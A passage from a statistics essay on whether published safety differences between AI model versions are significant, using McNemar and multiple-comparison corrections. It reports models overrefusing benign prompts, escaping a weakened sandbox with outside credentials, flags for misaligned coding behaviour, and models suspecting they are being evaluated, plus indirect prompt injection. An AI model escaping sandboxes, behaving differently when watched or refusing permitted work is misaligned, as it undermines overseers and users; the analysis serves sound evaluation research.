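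An unexpected result can still be worth pursuing, but it needs to be tested on new data. After his preliminary run pointed to self-interest, Kaplan wrote new questions on it and repeated the comparison. The drop appeared again, but it shrank from about 18 points to 12.

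## How many published version-to-version differences would survive?

Nobody appears to have systematically reanalysed the safety differences that developers publish between model versions. Card and colleagues estimated the statistical power of published comparisons in natural language processing, but did not retest them. A few recent safety papers apply paired tests to other kinds of comparison, with widely varying results.

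*BabelSafe* (2026) compares two guard models, which label prompts and answers as safe or harmful, on eight measures from existing safety benchmarks. On four of them, the paired bootstrap interval for the difference between the models includes zero. In *Think Before You Code* (2026), which tests ways of prompting models to write safer code, 258 of 288 paired comparisons were significant after the Holm correction. The other 30 either concerned whether the code worked, where scores were often near the maximum, or compared the paper's method with a reduced version of itself.

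*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closest to a reanalysis. It paired audit records by prompt and compared models with reasoning switched on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the bootstrap interval for the difference on one safety measure was just above zero, and the exact McNemar p-value was 0.0535. On another measure, the same comparison gave a difference of 5.2 percentage points and a p-value below one in ten million. So even for a single pair, whether a difference is statistically significant can depend on which behaviour the evaluator counts.

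These shares can't replace the missing figure, because researchers who propose a method compare it with alternatives they expect it to beat, whereas two releases of one model may differ very little. Published tables still allow a partial answer.

### Sorting a difference without prompt-level data

Developers often publish a rate for each model version without the results for each prompt. The rates and the number of prompts are sometimes enough to decide whether the difference would be significant in a paired test. This assumes that both models answered the same prompts, once each, and that the same judge labelled all the answers.

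A difference can't be significant under the exact version of McNemar's test if the net change (the difference multiplied by the number of prompts) is less than six. The smallest difference that could be significant is 6 percentage points on 100 prompts, 2.4 points on 250 and 0.6 points on 1,000.

If the net change is large enough, the reader can run an ordinary unpaired test on the two rates. When that test is significant, the chi-square version of McNemar's test will be too if the models' results are positively correlated, because a positive correlation shrinks the standard error. With zero correlation, the two tests can differ very slightly. This shortcut relies on large-sample approximations, so it is less trustworthy when there are only a handful of failures.

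A reader who doesn't want to assume anything about the correlation can use the worst case, in which the models never fail on the same prompt. Every failure is then a discordant pair. If the models failed on x₁ and x₂ prompts, the chi-square statistic is:

(x₁ − x₂)² / (x₁ + x₂)

Any overlap between their failures would raise this number, so a result that is significant here is significant for every possible paired table.

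Some differences reach the six-prompt minimum but are not significant in the unpaired test, and judging them requires prompt-level data. In the 400-prompt example, the net change is 12 prompts and the unpaired p-value is 0.13, but the two invented tables with those totals had different results in the paired test. The number of discordant pairs is enough to decide such cases, because the chi-square version of the paired test is significant when that number is no more than the squared net change divided by 3.84. The limit here is 37, so the table with 24 discordant pairs is significant and the one with 60 is not.

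The same reasoning works in reverse when a reader has the rates but not the number of prompts. For a difference δ and an average rate p̄, these are the two limits:

cannot pass the exact test: n < 6/δ

significant even without pairing: n > 3.84 × 2p̄(1 − p̄)/δ²

In both formulas, n is the number of independent prompts. If an evaluation repeats each prompt or translates it into several languages, n is smaller than the number of answers.

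### Anthropic's comparisons of Claude Opus

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that the harmless response rate rose from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4 to 98.76% for Opus 4.1, while refusals of benign requests rose from 0.05% to 0.08%. For the next version, Opus 4.5, the LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives a refusal rate on benign requests of 0.23%, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The comparison of Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 described at the start provides two more differences.

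| Versions | Behaviour | Old rate | New rate | Cannot pass the exact test below | Significant without pairing above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to 4.1 | Harmful answers | 2.73% | 1.24% | 400 prompts | 670 prompts |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | Harmful answers | 2.54% | 3.66% | 540 | 1,840 |
| Opus 4 to 4.1 | Over-refusal | 0.05% | 0.08% | 20,000 | 55,000 |
| Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | Over-refusal | 0.13% | 0.23% | 6,000 | 13,800 |
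| Opus 4.8 to 5 | Over-refusal | 0.35% | 0.09% | 2,300 | 2,500 |

Anthropic reports over-refusal rates of 0.05% ± 0.07% for Opus 4 and 0.08% ± 0.09% for Opus 4.1. These are the only results that can be assessed with some confidence, because they have margins of error. If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals, the number of independent answers behind each rate is about 1.96² × p(1 − p) divided by the square of the margin, or roughly 4,000. Opus 4 would then have refused twice and Opus 4.1 three times, a net change of one.

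This estimate is rough, because Anthropic may be averaging or adjusting the figures in some way. The same table gives Opus 4 a rate of 0.01% ± 0.07% with extended thinking, which by this formula would be less than a tenth of a refusal. Even so, the difference between 0.05% and 0.08% can't pass a significance test, because it would need at least 20,000 prompts, and a set that large would normally give margins less than half as wide as the published ones.

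Whether the other four differences would be significant depends on the number of prompts. With 1,000 independent harmful prompts, the improvement from Opus 4 to 4.1 would be significant even without pairing. The deterioration from Opus 4.8 to 5 could be significant only with pairing, which requires prompt-level data. Opus 5 would have failed on about 37 prompts and Opus 4.8 on about 25, and the chi-square version of McNemar's test would be significant only if both models failed on at least 13 of the same prompts. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, slightly below the typical value Wang found on correctness tests. With 2,000 prompts, both differences would be significant without pairing.

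The over-refusal differences are harder to establish because refusals of benign prompts are rare. With 2,000 benign prompts, none of the three differences would reach the six-prompt minimum. With 4,000, the fall from 0.35% to 0.09% would be significant, but it would still be a difference of only about 14 refusals against 4. The Opus 4.5 commentary describes the rise from 0.13% to 0.23% as important. That may be a fair description of its size, since the rate nearly doubled, but the rise would be only four more refusals in 4,000 prompts.

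The benign refusal rate used as the Opus 4.1 baseline also differs between sources, at 0.08% in the Opus 4.1 card and 0.13% in the Opus 4.5 commentary. The two figures may describe different settings, since the Opus 4.1 card gives 0.13% for the model without extended thinking. With the 0.08% baseline, the rise to Opus 4.5's 0.23% is 0.15 percentage points instead of 0.10.

Test sets change between versions too. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 introduced experimental sets of harder harmful and benign requests alongside the standard ones. The new sets help compare versions only if the developer also runs the older model on them.

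The September 2026 card for Opus 5.5 shows why readers need numbers as well as verbal descriptions. In its summary, Anthropic describes the model's harmless response rate as slightly lower than Opus 5's. Its election integrity results were also slightly lower, but "within the margin of error". If that phrase means the two models' separate intervals overlap, a paired test could still find a difference.

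### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the larger gains is in resistance to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. With about 170 independent queries, this difference would reach the six-prompt minimum, and the unpaired test would also be significant. OpenAI averages over queries, but if several queries belong to one attack, the sample size should be the number of attacks.

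Readers can test some of the card's claims without knowing the rates. Astra scored higher than Sol in all six categories of an evaluation for users under 18. If the two models were equally safe, each category would be about equally likely to favor either one, and all six would favor the same model one time in 32. The calculation is the same as for six discordant pairs in one direction (p = 0.031). This result shows that the models differ somewhere in the evaluation, but not by how much or in which categories.

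OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Under the worst-case formula, halving a count is significant if the larger count is at least 24, because 24 against 12 gives a chi-square statistic of 4. If Sol received fewer than 24 flags, significance would depend on whether the two models were flagged on the same tasks.

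On harmful requests that combine text and images, Astra did slightly worse than Sol in the hate category. OpenAI says this decline is not statistically significant, but a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a real decline.

Statistical significance has limited meaning on these sets because of how OpenAI built them. Its main benchmark consists of difficult conversations from real use, chosen because existing models were not handling them well. The fixed jailbreak set contains attacks that other models generated to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says the lower refusal rates of those earlier models are therefore expected.

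Choosing prompts this way can favor the newer model for two reasons. First, suppose a model fails a prompt half the time, and the developer adds that prompt to the set after seeing it fail. If the original failure counts as the old model's result, even an exact copy of the model will seem to do better. Rerunning the old model removes this bias, and OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of earlier models. Second, the prompts target the old model's weaknesses and may miss new ones, which rerunning doesn't fix. A significant gain on the jailbreak set is therefore good evidence that Astra resists attacks designed for its predecessors, but weaker evidence about attacks designed for Astra.

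OpenAI generated half of the jailbreak prompts with an attacker that it had not used to create training data. This guards against the possibility that Astra had only learned one attacker's patterns, but both attackers targeted the same earlier models.

On September 22, after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's figures on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration. It also updated some of its alignment tests and published new results for Astra on them. It warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

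### A large drop in sandbox escapes

The newest comparison is also one of the clearest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products built on one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Before the release, Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment that is supposed to limit what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside, across more than 1,800 scenarios:

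| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |

The drops from 39% to 21% and from 21% to 3.1% are far past the threshold for significance, even in an unpaired test. Many of the 1,800 scenarios may be variations on a few themes, but both drops would still be significant if the set carried only as much information as about 50 independent scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which is too few to be significant in the exact test, so their order in the table is not evidence of a real difference.

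These rates describe what models do as agents, not how often they refuse or give harmful answers. It is also unclear how well the rates predict behaviour outside a test. Both new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Some of the drop could come from models recognising the test, and no significance test on these results could detect that.

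Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocks by Fable's safety filters in early testing of version 5.2 than with version 5.1. This figure can't be classified in the same way because it comes from use of Anthropic's products. If the two versions received different requests, there are no pairs to compare, and that difference could explain part of the drop.

### Three versions of Claude Opus with prompt-level results

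Weidener and colleagues compared model versions without needing any of these approximations. Their 19 models included Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, which each answered the 141 protein-design prompts five times, with the same system prompt and judges. A third of the prompts concern harmless human proteins, a third proteins from dangerous pathogens (the "borderline" group), and a third involve the most tightly regulated pathogens or toxins (the "dual-use" group).

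| Prompts | Opus 4.5 refused | Opus 4.6 refused | Opus 4.7 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |

The researchers had all three versions' answers for 703 of the 705 combinations of prompt and attempt. Cochran's Q was 212.43, far beyond what chance could explain. They then compared each pair of versions with McNemar's test.

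Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on six answers, three in each direction. Weidener and colleagues report a p-value of 0.68 because they applied the continuity correction to a gap of zero, but the exact p-value for a 3–3 split is 1. With so few disagreements in either direction, the two versions were almost identical on these prompts, which is a stronger result than finding no significant difference.

Opus 4.7 refused 112 times where Opus 4.6 did not, and the reverse happened once. Counting every answer as a separate result gives a difference of 15.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.4. Taking the majority label for each prompt gives 23 new refusals and no reversals, a difference of 16.3 points with a standard error of about 3.1.

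The larger standard error is the right one for a claim about prompts of this kind. Its square is about five times that of the smaller one, as the inflation factor predicts when the five answers to each prompt nearly always agree. Asking each prompt five times therefore added almost no information about the difference. The difference is still statistically significant. The 95% interval based on prompts runs from 10.2 to 22.4 points, and the chance of 23 fair coin tosses all landing the same way is about one in four million.

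Treating each set of three related prompts as one unit still gives 23 against 0, because all 23 changed prompts belong to different sets. An even more cautious analysis could treat each of the eight task types as one unit. Opus 4.7 became stricter on seven of them and more permissive on none, which gives p = 0.016.

Of the 23 new refusals, 21 were on benign prompts and two were on borderline requests for scripts to analyse data. All three versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so refusals of those prompts could not increase. The significant change is an increase in over-refusal, and it may come from a filter around the model instead of the model itself, for the reasons given above.

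The published rates alone would have been enough to reach the right verdict in both comparisons. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have the same overall rate, so there is no net change to test. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, an unpaired test with 141 prompts gives p = 0.0004.

Together with the earlier examples, this makes ten version-to-version differences with published rates:

| Verdict | Number | Differences |
|---|---|---|
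| Survives | 3 | Refusals from Opus 4.6 to 4.7; sandbox escapes from Mythos 5 to 5.1 and from 5.1 to 5.2 |
| Cannot pass the exact test | 2 | Over-refusal from Opus 4 to 4.1; refusals from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 |
| Depends on the number of independent prompts, and perhaps on prompt-level data | 5 | Harmful answers from Opus 4 to 4.1 and from 4.8 to 5; over-refusal from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 and from 4.8 to 5; prompt injection from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |

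Three of the ten differences survive, but that share is not an estimate of how many published differences would, because ten differences from two companies are not a representative sample. The three that survive all exceed 15 percentage points, while the largest of the five that remain open is 3.6 points.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The verdicts above treat each difference as the only one tested. System cards usually compare two versions on many harm categories at once, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on two equally safe models, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even at the 2% false-positive rate that Fagerland and colleagues found on average for the exact version of McNemar's test, the chance would be 33%, still too high for anyone who plans to report whichever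 category stands out.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, a p-value has to be below 0.0025, which raises the minimum number of discordant pairs, all in one direction, from six to ten. The Holm correction detects more differences with the same protection against false alarms. Weidener and colleagues used Bonferroni for their three comparisons of Claude Opus, which lowered the threshold to 0.0167, and the split of 112 to 1 easily meets it.

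The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator examined, including those left out of the report. Anthropic reports in its summary for Opus 5.5 that the model improved in long conversations about biological weapons but got worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. These changes may all be real. But when someone picks the largest changes from a longer list, a few will look impressive by chance, so each p-value should account for the number of comparisons on the full list.

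Chandrahas applied the Holm correction to all 36 pairwise comparisons among nine models on a leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks them by accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions that tests academic and professional knowledge rather than safety. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065.

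This finding probably overstates how many of the gaps are noise. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test, and accepts that a paired test could reduce the number of non-significant gaps but not increase it. The three non-significant gaps have p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 before correction. A paired test would find all three significant even after correction if the models' results had a correlation of only about 0.1, and Wang's typical figure for such tests is about 0.5. Chandrahas expects the same analysis to expose noise in any public leaderboard, but on this one, all three gaps may have missed significance because the prompt-level data weren't available.

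Evaluators lose less statistical power to correction if they decide in advance which comparisons matter. The public results for XSTest, the prompt set by Röttger and colleagues, cover 81 models on 450 prompts, which makes 3,240 possible pairs. If an evaluator tested every pair with a Bonferroni correction, a difference would need at least 17 discordant prompts, all in the same direction, or 3.8 points, to be significant. The minimum falls to six prompts, or 1.3 points, if the evaluator had planned only to compare one new version with its predecessor.

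The Holm and Bonferroni corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose five harm categories give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.60. Only the first is significant after the Holm correction, but the first four are significant with Benjamini–Hochberg.

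The right choice depends on the harm a mistake would do. A company that wants to advertise an improvement in a particular category should use a strict correction. A team looking for deteriorations before a release has more reason to worry about missing one than about a false alarm. In the earlier example, where the new model introduced six failures on weapons prompts and fixed none, the p-value was 0.031. If weapons and drugs were the only categories tested, that result would survive the Holm correction, because the p-value for drugs was much smaller and would be held to the stricter threshold. If the developer had also tested 18 categories in which nothing changed, the corrected p-value for weapons would be 0.59. The six new failures would still deserve attention. The team can treat the uncorrected result as a warning, write new weapons prompts and test both versions again, with only one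 comparison to make.
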